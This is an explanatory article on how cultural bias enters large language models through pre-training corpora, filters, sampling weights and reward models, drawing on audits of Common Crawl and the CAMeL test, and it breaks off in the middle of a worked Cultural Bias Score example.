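# Cultural representation and bias in the data and reward models that train large language models

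## How a language model is trained, and four senses of cultural bias

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its knowledge of the world comes from the text its developers train it on, and how it answers comes largely from examples and judgements that people or other AI models supply later. Some countries, languages and social groups account for a great deal of this material and others for hardly any. Researchers who study cultural bias in language models examine how this imbalance affects the people who use them.

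Suppose a user types "How should I plan my wedding?" without naming a country. The model generates advice to set a budget in dollars, pick bridesmaids and hold a rehearsal dinner the night before. A couple in Ohio could use this advice, but it would be of little use to a couple in Dhaka, who may be expecting a turmeric ceremony and a reception given by the groom's family. Several different faults in training can produce this answer, and they need different fixes.

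### The stages of training

Training starts with the pre-training corpus, a very large body of mostly web text. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the cultural content in datasets from each stage of training, reports that one public corpus, CulturaX, holds about 7.18 billion documents after cleaning. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and which words tend to appear together, such as "bride" with "white dress" in some texts and with "red sari" in others.

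Developers call the result a base model. It only continues text. Given the wedding question, it may well produce five more questions in the style of an online forum, where such lists are common.

The remaining stages are called post-training. Developers first fine-tune the base model on instruction data, which pairs prompts with example answers. Dolci Instruct, the set that Sahu and colleagues examined for this stage, has about 2.15 million entries, some of them machine-written. The model learns to answer questions, roughly how long, organised and polite an answer should be, and what a good answer contains. If the people who wrote the examples about weddings all had one kind of wedding in mind, the model learns that idea of a wedding too.

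Developers next collect preference data. Annotators, who are people the developer pays or recruits, read several answers to the same prompt and mark the best one. An AI model can also do this, as in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Judging answers is easier than writing them, and it captures qualities such as tact that are hard to put into instructions. Annotators cannot read every answer a model will give, so developers train a reward model on their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and it is trained to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.

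To make the final model, developers have the fine-tuned model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and shift the model towards answers that score well. Some skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences. Many now add a further round of training on reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code. However, a preference judgement can only rank the answers shown. For example, an annotator who sees two wedding plans, both set in a church, can only choose between church weddings.

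### Culture by proxy

Neither these datasets nor the tests that researchers run on finished models have a column for culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined the word, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing a definition precise enough to compute with. Each paper instead used a dataset as a proxy for culture. Demographic proxies pick out a group of people by region, language, religion or age, while semantic proxies pick out a subject such as food, kinship or etiquette. A study of festivals in Indonesia uses both, with the country as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one.

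Region and language are the most common proxies for culture. Of 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Each is imprecise. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that French is the official language of 29 countries, so a question about weddings in French could come from Lyon, Port-au-Prince or Kinshasa. Countries are also imprecise proxies, because one country can have many wedding customs and neighbouring countries can share them. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that the choice of demographic categories follows Western debates about diversity and so tends to miss caste, which in India may matter more to a wedding than any of the usual categories.

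Three further proxies cover values, factual knowledge and norms. To measure values, researchers compare a model's answers to survey questions with national averages, especially those from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They test factual knowledge with quizzes about foods, holidays and customs. For norms, they often use NormAd, a collection of about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, and ask the model to judge whether a character behaved acceptably. In one story, a guest in Zimbabwe brings a box of pastries to a friend's house.

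Anthropologists would call most of this thin description, an outsider's record that people of a certain type do a certain thing. Thick description adds the participants' own account of why they do it. "Guests give cash" is thin, while a thick description would explain who gives how much, what the sum acknowledges, and who will take offence. Almost no benchmark tests for that kind of detail. Any finding about a model's "culture" is therefore a finding about some proxy, and a good score on one proxy is weak evidence of a good score on another.

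### Culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias

Recent audits of training data sort cultural content with a scheme from AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They read 20 benchmarks (standard test sets) closely and asked what each one took culture to be. Four conceptions emerged, and weddings can illustrate all of them:

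- *Culture as knowledge*: facts, traditions and symbols that someone can recall. What happens at a turmeric ceremony?
- *Culture as preference*: shared moral, social or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings. Should parents have a say in whom their children marry?
- *Culture as dynamics*: culture as something people do in a particular situation, with a particular audience. What should a guest bring to a wedding in Egypt?
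- *Culture as bias*: stereotypes and unfair generalisations about a group. A Japanese and a British friend both came to the party, so which of them was the rude guest?

The Egyptian gift and the rude guest resemble examples that Sahu and colleagues gave to the language model that labelled their roughly 5.6 million data items. They added one tag for cultural references that fit none of the four headings and another for text with no cultural content. The "bias" tag describes a kind of content and does not mean that the dataset is at fault. Much of the material with this tag comes from sets such as BBQ, whose makers wrote questions that invite stereotyped answers to test for stereotyping.

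These categories are not very firm. Sahu and colleagues had three people label a sample and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean for the cultural tags, but reached 0.94 for the place a text was about. The two papers also classify NormAd differently: AlKhamissi and colleagues put it under preference, and Sahu and colleagues put it mostly under dynamics. The scheme is good enough for comparing large datasets, where errors partly cancel, but it is unreliable for classifying any single item. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticize the best-known benchmarks for focusing heavily on knowledge and preference, the two conceptions that are easiest to score.

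### Coverage, association, default and steerability

The taxonomy describes what is in a text. A separate set of terms describes what can go wrong.

*Coverage* is how much of a dataset comes from, or is about, a given language, place or group. A coverage gap means the model had little to learn from. If the corpus holds only a few dozen pages on Bangladeshi weddings, no later stage of training can bring out knowledge that was missing from those pages.

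*Association* is what a model links to a culture's names, places, foods or people. Associations can be skewed even when there is plenty of material about the culture. For example, a model might include a palace and an elephant in every Indian wedding it describes, which is flattering but inaccurate for nearly all weddings in India.

The *cultural default* is the culture or set of values a model expresses when the user doesn't specify one. The bridesmaids and the rehearsal dinner are examples of this.

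*Steerability* is how well a model takes on another perspective when asked. A model fails at this if a user planning a wedding adds "we live in Dhaka" and the reply changes the menu but keeps the rehearsal dinner. Reward models can fail in the same way, by giving a church wedding the higher score even when the prompt includes that detail.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, makes a related distinction between erasure, where a group never appears in answers to open prompts, and stereotyping, where it appears in distorted form. Erasure describes the output, and its cause could be either a coverage gap or a one-sided default. A few more prompts usually show which. A tester can ask the wedding question without naming a country, ask it again with Bangladesh named, and then test what the model knows about Bangladeshi weddings. If naming the country fixes the answer, the problem was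 the default. If naming it does not help but the model passes the knowledge test, the problem is steerability. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite evidence of this in models that could state how countries differ in their values but failed to adjust their advice. If the model also fails the knowledge test, a coverage gap is the most likely explanation, although only the training data could confirm it. If the answer is about Bangladesh but focuses on dowry disputes, the problem is probably association.

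### Three hard cases

Take a model that knows every country's customs and always assumes one country. By the definitions above its coverage is fine and its default is not, and real models come close to this. Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on where the asker lives, such as the emergency number or the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. They then took the answers in the 11 languages other than English and computed

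B = P(observed) − P(expected),

where P(observed) is how often a reply included the American answer and P(expected) is how often that answer is also correct somewhere the language is spoken. The subtraction matters because of coincidences. Indonesia's drinking age is 21 too, so "21" in reply to an Indonesian question proves nothing. On average the American answer appeared in 50% of replies against an expected 26%. Outright replacement of the local fact was fairly rare, at 6.5% of replies. More often, in 17.5%, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one unasked.

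Models do have this cultural knowledge, and they use it when the prompt calls for it. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green, the usual colour there, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They compared English prompts that opened with "I live in" and a country against prompts that signalled the culture only through their language. The gap usually exceeded 10 percentage points, and a single local word at the start, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of it. Those models were from 2024, but the pattern has lasted. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns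 when asked about them directly, but shift towards men when they write media content in Hindi, Yoruba or Swahili.

Naming the country is only a partial fix. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, 30 for each prompt, and found that the stories became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt named a place. The loss of variety was clear in Google's Gemma 2 models and within the margin of error for GPT-4o. Improving the default can therefore worsen the association, which is a good reason to treat the two separately.

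The second case is a model with ample text about a group, most of it hostile. For example, a minority's weddings might appear in the corpus mainly in complaints about noise and reports of forced marriage. A count of documents would show excellent coverage, and adding more text of the same sort would raise the count while making the model worse. Coverage means text that comes *from* a group or is *about* it, and these hostile pages are about the group but written by other people. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar confusion in research on "racial bias", a term used in some papers for prejudice in what a text expresses and in others for unequal treatment of the people who write. This model's association is skewed regardless of how much text there is. Its steerability is probably poor too, since it has only outsiders' accounts to draw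 on when asked for the group's own view of its weddings.

A model can also be fluent in a language because its developers translated English text into it. By the language proxy it has good coverage, but it gives the same wedding advice in Swahili that it would give a couple in Ohio. Such data is common because translation is a cheap way to add languages. Sahu and colleagues themselves translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages for one experiment, and they warn that translation without local adaptation does not add cultural diversity. At first, this model looks the same as one that has the local knowledge but defaults to American answers. If the user adds "we live in Mombasa", the model with local knowledge can correct its advice, while the translated one can offer only what English text happened to mention about Mombasa.

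### A skew and a wrong

All four terms describe departures from some standard of evenness or accuracy, but a departure doesn't necessarily wrong anybody. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, and point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women were 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but showing that either is unjust would require a moral standard and more facts. A developer might also train on deliberately unrepresentative data because the existing state of affairs is unjust, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

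The choice of standard can reverse a finding of bias even before moral questions come into it. Mor-Lan and colleagues also tested which countries a model favours among those that share a language. In Spanish, Mexico and Spain were over-represented and Honduras and Nicaragua under-represented, against a baseline that gives countries roughly equal weight whatever their size. But a country with ten times the speakers scored only 0.19 higher on their scale, where 1 means exactly its expected share. Relative to their number of speakers, the small countries are therefore over-represented, and the data cannot settle whether fairness is owed to countries or to speakers.

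*AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) defines bias as a broken symmetry, harmless in itself, and gives three grounds for objecting to one: it makes the system less accurate, it treats people unfairly, or it departs from a sound procedure. Some skews are not objectionable on any of these grounds. A user who asks for a Punjabi wedding, for example, wants an answer tilted heavily towards Punjab. Conversely, a model that reproduced the hostile corpus in exact proportion would show no skew relative to its data, but it would still demean the people described.

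Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured. They asked researchers to state what the harm is, who suffers it and why. They distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise that it exists. The Dhaka couple suffers a mild representational harm. They lose a few minutes and learn that they have to specify their kind of wedding because it isn't the default. A person in Spain who asks for the emergency number and gets 911 instead of 112 faces the same kind of default, with much more at stake.

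## Coverage: what the pre-training text contains and what filters remove

Most of the web text that language models learn from comes from one archive, published by the American non-profit Common Crawl. Its crawler follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Common Crawl publishes a new batch about once a month, each with roughly two to three billion web addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). The datasets that Common Crawl lists as derived from its archive include Google's C4 and MADLAD-400 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. What a base model could have learned about a culture therefore depends heavily on which pages the crawler found and which of them the filters kept.

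### Languages and their speakers

English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists page shares from the March crawl next to each language's number of first- and second-language speakers. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers (%) |
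|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 2.7 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 5.1 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 10.3 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
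| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

English has by far the most pages, but Czech and Icelandic have about four times as many per speaker. Basque, with 750,000 speakers, has the same share of pages as Tamil, with 85 million. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) plots speakers against web addresses and describes the same divide in terms of income, with languages of wealthy countries widespread online and those of low- and middle-income countries scarce even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Part of the reason is that about a third of the world's people do not use the internet, according to a figure from the UN's telecommunications agency cited in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Income is not the only factor. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to Filipinos writing mostly in English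 online.

Persian made up only 0.70% of pages in July, but in a crawl of two to three billion pages that is still 14 to 21 million. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues on these grounds that Persian is short of labelled data, not digital text. Fijian, at 0.0001%, has two or three thousand pages. Several widely spoken African languages also have little text for their number of speakers. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, lists 239 megabytes of Yoruba text in MADLAD-400 for 46 million speakers, or about five characters per speaker. Hausa and Amharic have eight or nine, and Swahili has between 23 and 34.

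Text in small languages also arrives irregularly. In the archive's news collection, *Infini-News* (2026) found that English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each supply millions of articles a month. The smallest languages supply ten thousand to a million times fewer, and the crawler finds one publisher in some months and none in others. A model trained on this text may be able to describe one election or festival season in detail but not the next.

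Models also tend to perform worse in languages with less text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of web pages, with a correlation of 0.86, though newer models have narrowed the gap. The correlation probably overstates the effect of web text, because leading developers also do extra work after pre-training on the languages with the most pages. The test also measures command of a language, not cultural knowledge.

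### How sure the English figure is

Estimates of the English share of the web run from 20% to 50%, depending on what is counted. In August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of sites in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, close to the World Bank's "nearly half". OBDILCI, a research group that studies languages online, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19% in its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026). The group's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) argues that earlier methods favour English because they overlook that some sites come in several languages. Those methods count a hotel site with an English home page and seven translations only as English, while the newer method counts all eight languages.

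Neither survey is very reliable. In W3Techs's yearly figures, German falls from 6.0% of sites in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and returns to 5.6% by 2025, which looks more like a change in the sampling than in the German web. OBDILCI's figures for the whole web are partly estimates. When the group ran its detector on the million most visited sites, English made up 22%, but Chinese made up less than 3%.

The crawl's figure matters most for language models because developers train on the crawl, not on the whole web. The rival estimates help show whether the crawler adds its own skew, and it does if OBDILCI's estimates are even roughly right. OBDILCI estimates that Arabic makes up 3.65% of web pages, compared with 0.65% of the crawl, and that Tagalog makes up 0.76%, compared with 0.01%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and in December 2024 it began asking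 speakers of other languages to help it find more sites.

The tilt towards English grows as people turn the crawl into datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that English-only datasets make up 57% of the data volume on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share data, while English accounts for 42% of crawled pages. Spanish drops from 4.4% of pages to 0.2% of the volume. These figures are rough because only about a tenth of the datasets declare a language, and they cover all kinds of machine learning data.

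### Language, place and subject

Doubling the amount of Hindi in a corpus may not add much text from India or about it. The new pages could be Delhi newspaper reports, a Chinese shopping site's Hindi catalogue, or a Russian site's account of a war in Europe. All three are in Hindi, but only the newspaper reports come from India, and even those may be about other countries.

The web domains that supplied most of the material in *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages, include several foreign sites. The Hindi version of Alibaba, the Chinese trading site, ranks fourth with about 278,000 entries, just ahead of the Hindi daily Amar Ujala. A Bangladeshi government portal ranks eighth. The German state broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the Hindi edition of a Russian military site are further down.

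In some small languages, governments write a good part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, against a list of state media outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer. Russian and Chinese also have a great deal of state media, but they have so much other text that its share was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. According to the study, some of these differences may come from how the crawler and the filters work and not from the web itself.

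Place of origin is the hardest of the three to count. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by the ending of the web address, such as .ke for Kenya, and notes that this cannot work for .com or .net. It reports that in the March 2025 crawl, about 55% of addresses had a generic ending like these and 42% had a country ending. Language does little to show where the remaining pages come from, because English and French can be expected in every region of the world, according to the *Corpus of Global Language Use*, which collects text samples by country.

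Subject matter is easier to identify, since a reader or a model can usually identify the place a text is about. Sahu and colleagues tagged texts with these locations. When they added languages to a dataset one at a time, from largest to smallest, the number of places mentioned kept rising while the proportion of cultural content levelled off. Adding languages therefore covers more places, but each language brings roughly the usual mix of product pages and technical text.

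Text about a group is also often written by outsiders. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, give the example of the phrase "Black women", which may occur more often in other people's descriptions than in Black women's writing about themselves. None of the three counts would reveal this, because such pages could still be in the right language, from the right country and on the right subject.

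### Machine-translated pages

Much of the web text that looks locally written was machine-translated from another language. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched web text in 90 languages for sentences with the same meaning. Of the sentences that had a match, 57% existed in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations tended to be, which suggests that machines produced them. Sentences that appeared in many languages also came disproportionately from short, low-value articles of the kind that sites publish in bulk for advertising revenue.

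The 57% is a share of sentences that have at least one translation, though people often quote it as a share of the whole web. The finding is still serious for small languages, because machine translations make up a large fraction of all the text in them.

A page translated into Hindi is counted as Hindi, but its origin and usually its subject are those of the original, and it contains the translation software's mistakes. Some developers add translated text deliberately. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small model for Hindi, lists a mathematics collection and a general English corpus among its sources, both translated into Hindi. Translation is a sensible way to get more text about algebra, but for text about weddings it has the drawback already seen with translated Swahili. Both kinds of text count as Hindi, so when developers report only language shares, readers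 cannot tell how much of the coverage is local.

### Who makes the datasets

Datasets can also be classified by the organisation that assembled them. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets to the organisations that released them, and assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. African and South American organisations created under 0.2% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read) and under 0.2% of the hours of speech and video. North American and European organisations created 93% of the text.

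The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly countries contribute data, from 0 if every country contributes equally to 1 if one country contributes everything. For text, it was 0.92. The number of contributing countries has risen every year, but the coefficient has not changed significantly since 2013 because the large producers have grown too. The distribution of languages has followed nearly the same pattern. The only improvement was in the range of language families in text, and it came largely from a few big projects such as xP3x.

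The text part of the audit covers only post-training data, although the 0.2% figure is often cited, including by Peters and colleagues, as a statement about pre-training. The audit also records who packaged a dataset, not who wrote the text, so a collection of Yoruba proverbs released by an American university counts as American. It is therefore good evidence about who decides what goes into public datasets, but only indirect evidence about whose writing models are trained on.

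### What happens to a page on its way into a corpus

Raw crawl data is full of menus, spam and error messages, and developers discard most of it. The same data might also contain a blog post about a wedding in Lagos, written in Nigerian English with some Yoruba and a few lines of Pidgin.

*Language identification.* A small program predicts each page's language. Common Crawl uses a detector that covers 160 languages and reports each page under the one ranked first. English corpora often require near certainty. C4, for example, kept a page only if its detector gave English a probability of at least 99%, so a post that switches from English into Yoruba could easily be excluded.

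A more basic problem for rare languages is that even an accurate language detector can fill their corpora with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl of 2.5 billion pages contains 1 billion in English and 2,500 in Fijian, and the detector mistakes one English page in 100,000 for Fijian. It will label 10,000 English pages as Fijian, so four out of five pages in the Fijian corpus will be in English. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteers checked samples from 205 such single-language corpora and found at least 15 with no usable text. Better detectors need better tests, and *CommonLID* (2026) provides one with about 373,000 lines of web text that people labelled in 109 language varieties, though 31 of those varieties have 100 lines or fewer.

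*Rules and blocklists.* The next filters are simple rules about form. MADLAD-400 drops pages of fewer than five sentences, and C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Rules like these work best on writing that looks like English. Thai does not end sentences with a full stop or put spaces between words, so rules that count full stops or spaces give wrong results for Thai text. Many corpora also use a blocklist. C4 removed any page that contained a listed word, even in a quoted song lyric.

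A *quality classifier* is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of pages someone has chosen as good. The developer keeps the pages that score above a cut-off. If the chosen pages are encyclopedia articles, the Lagos post will probably score poorly because of its jokes and its long account of the aunties' matching outfits.

Finally, deduplication software compares pages by the short word sequences they share and keeps one copy of nearly identical pages. This saves training time and stops models from memorising spam. It also treats prayers, proverbs and other texts that people repeat because they value them the same way as copied advertisements.

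### Three audits of who was removed

The makers of early corpora described their filters but did not check whom the filters affected. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the pages that C4's blocklist had removed with those it had kept, using a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed, and a fair number of those removed contained nothing sexual or offensive. Sexual content, the blocklist's main target, made up only about a third of what it had removed.

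The dialect labels are approximate because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets, but a gap of 42% to 6% is too large for that alone to explain. The same audit found that about half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for filtering GPT-3's training data, which favoured pages similar to Wikipedia, books and links popular on Reddit. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which suited the test because the writers are of similar age and do the same kind of writing, and the location of each school is public. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored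 higher. The scores did not track other notions of quality, since reliable news sources scored no higher than unreliable ones, and prize-winning books scored no higher than other books.

Both audits had to infer who the writers were. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead collected 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then applied ten common filters to the owners' sites. Some of the quality classifiers mostly kept or dropped sites according to their topic. Some language detectors missed English from particular parts of the world, so the Lagos post could disappear from an English corpus because of where its author learned English.

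### Filters since 2024

Filtering now relies less on crude blocklists like C4's and more on classifiers. To build FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Hugging Face had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages for their value in teaching school-level material, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. DataComp-LM, a research project from the same year, trained its classifier with machine-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply as examples of good text, and kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Models trained on text filtered in these ways do better on standard tests, most of which cover school and university subjects.

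The method has since spread to other languages. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* includes instructions for a language model to grade Hindi pages from 1 to 5. Such a model learned what counts as a good page largely from English text.

A filter's effect on cultural content depends partly on which subjects it favors. Nearly two thirds of the sampled documents in CulturaX, a web corpus, had some cultural content. Sahu and colleagues found it in 88% of pages on the humanities and arts and 74% of general pages, such as recipes and lifestyle blogs, but in only 15% of science pages and 17% of technology pages. A filter that replaces general pages with science pages will therefore reduce the amount of cultural content in a corpus, even if nobody intended it to.

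In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English models to identify the safety filters developers use to remove harmful text, then tested those filters. The filters reduced harmful content but, like the older filtering of C4, also removed text that mentions groups vulnerable to discrimination, leaving those groups less visible in the data.

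*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pipeline that adjusts its filtering rules to each language instead of applying English cut-offs everywhere, and used it on more than 1,000 languages. In a new use of deduplication, the pipeline removes extra copies of a page but records how many there were, so developers can repeat good-quality pages that many sites had copied. Models trained on the result did better than models trained on earlier multilingual corpora. The pipeline improves how well filters handle each language, but it is not designed to balance countries or communities within a language.

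### Sampling weights

After filtering, a developer decides how often the model will see each language. If the model read the corpus in its natural proportions, small languages would hardly register. The usual remedy is to draw text from language *i* with probability

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α,

where n_i is the amount of text in that language and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the proportions stay natural, and with α = 0 every language gets an equal share. Some papers express the same idea as a "temperature" T, with α = 1/T.

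Suppose a corpus has 900 units of English and 1 unit of Swahili. Swahili's natural share is 1/901, or about 0.1%. Raising each count to the power α = 0.3 reduces English to 900^0.3, or about 7.7, and leaves Swahili at 1. Swahili's share is then 1/8.7, or about 11.5%.

| α | Swahili share | Share relative to natural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 104 |
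| 0 | 50% | 451 |

Google's multilingual BERT used 0.7. Two later models, Facebook's XLM-R and Google's mT5, used 0.3.

The extra Swahili comes from repeating the same text. In a training run of 901 units, the model would read its single unit of Swahili 104 times and most of the English once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that the first four or so passes over a text are worth nearly as much as new text, and that the benefit of further passes then fades. A later method, UniMax (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), therefore divides the training run among languages as evenly as it can while capping repeats. With a cap of four, Swahili would get 4 of the 901 units, or 0.4%. This is far below 11.5% because so little Swahili text is available. Each added language also takes up some of the model's capacity.

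Raising a language's weight repeats everything in its data. If a developer raises the weight of Uyghur a hundredfold, the model also trains a hundred times as often on the state media pages and any machine translations or mislabelled English. Because the weights apply to whole languages, Spanish text from Honduras gets the same weight as Spanish text from Spain, and reweighting doesn't change the balance the crawler and filters left between them.

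### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot check what text most leading models were trained on or what was filtered out. OpenAI published language statistics for GPT-3 in 2020, and English made up about 93% of the words. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a survey of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, notes that makers of later proprietary models have withheld comparable figures. Meta gave a rough breakdown for Llama 3 in 2024: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Fully open projects publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its OLMo models, and the Swiss model Apertus (2025) comes with documentation of a corpus in over 1,800 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Audits of pre-training data therefore mostly study open corpora, and their findings apply to commercial models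 only if the companies use similar sources and filters.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Providers must give the types of data, their size in broad bands, and a description of the languages. They must also name the main public datasets and describe licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For web pages they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. The template also covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

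The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The summaries will be of limited use for measuring coverage. The size bands are very wide, with one covering 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, and the template does not require a table of shares by language or country. A list of domains only partly shows where text comes from, because more than half of crawled addresses have endings such as .com that do not identify a country. Most of the text in languages like Fijian or Tigrinya is also on small sites, which will mostly fall in the 90% of domains that a provider does not have to list.

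## Association: how word statistics favour one culture's names, places and foods

A model trained on a great deal of Arabic text can still complete an Arabic sentence with words from the wrong culture. "Going for a drink" usually means coffee or tea in the Arab world, but when researchers gave models Arabic sentences to complete, some of the completions mentioned alcohol, even where the sentence referred to Islamic prayer. This happens partly because of how often words appear together in the training text, and partly because of features of Arabic that have little to do with culture.

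### From counts to guesses

The simplest kind of language model is a table of counts. A 4-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the previous three in its training text. Suppose a three-word phrase about arriving in a city comes before "Paris" 900 times and before "Nouakchott", the capital of Mauritania, 30 times. The model will give Paris thirty times the probability of Nouakchott, even if the sentence opened with a remark about touring the Arab world, because that remark falls outside the three-word window.

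A large language model's predictions depend on the whole prompt, so the opening remark can raise Nouakchott's probability. But the model learned how much to raise it from the same text. If that text rarely mentions Nouakchott, the increase may be too small to overcome a thirtyfold disadvantage.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes the general pattern with a formula. When a common fact and a rare one share most of their wording, the rate at which models wrongly produce the common one is roughly

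R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where P is how many times more popular the common fact is, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in relative popularity therefore adds about the same amount to the error rate. Popularity does not explain every mistake, however. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in 40% to 70% of wrong answers the model named something more popular than the correct answer. If popularity made no difference, one might expect about half.

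### The Cultural Bias Score

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built the first large test of this effect for Arabic. Their dataset, CAMeL, has 20,368 Arab and Western items of eight types, including first names, dishes, drinks, cities and sports clubs. It also has 628 sentences from Twitter, each with one item blanked out. Only an Arab item makes sense in 250 of them, while an item from any culture would fit in the other 378.

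For a sentence t, N Arab items a_i and M Western items b_j of the same type, the Cultural Bias Score is

CBS = (1 / NM) Σ_i Σ_j 1[P(b_j | t) > P(a_i | t)],

where P is the probability that the model gives an item in the blank, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. In other words, it is the share of Arab–Western pairs in which the Western item gets the higher probability. Take the sentence "Today's lunch is Arab, I've cooked ___", with two Arab dishes, three Western ones and some invented probabilities:

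| | Makloube (0.004) | Mansaf (0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagne (0.005) | Western higher | Western higher |
| Pizza (0.003) | Arab higher | Western higher |
| Ravioli (0.001) | Arab higher | Arab higher |

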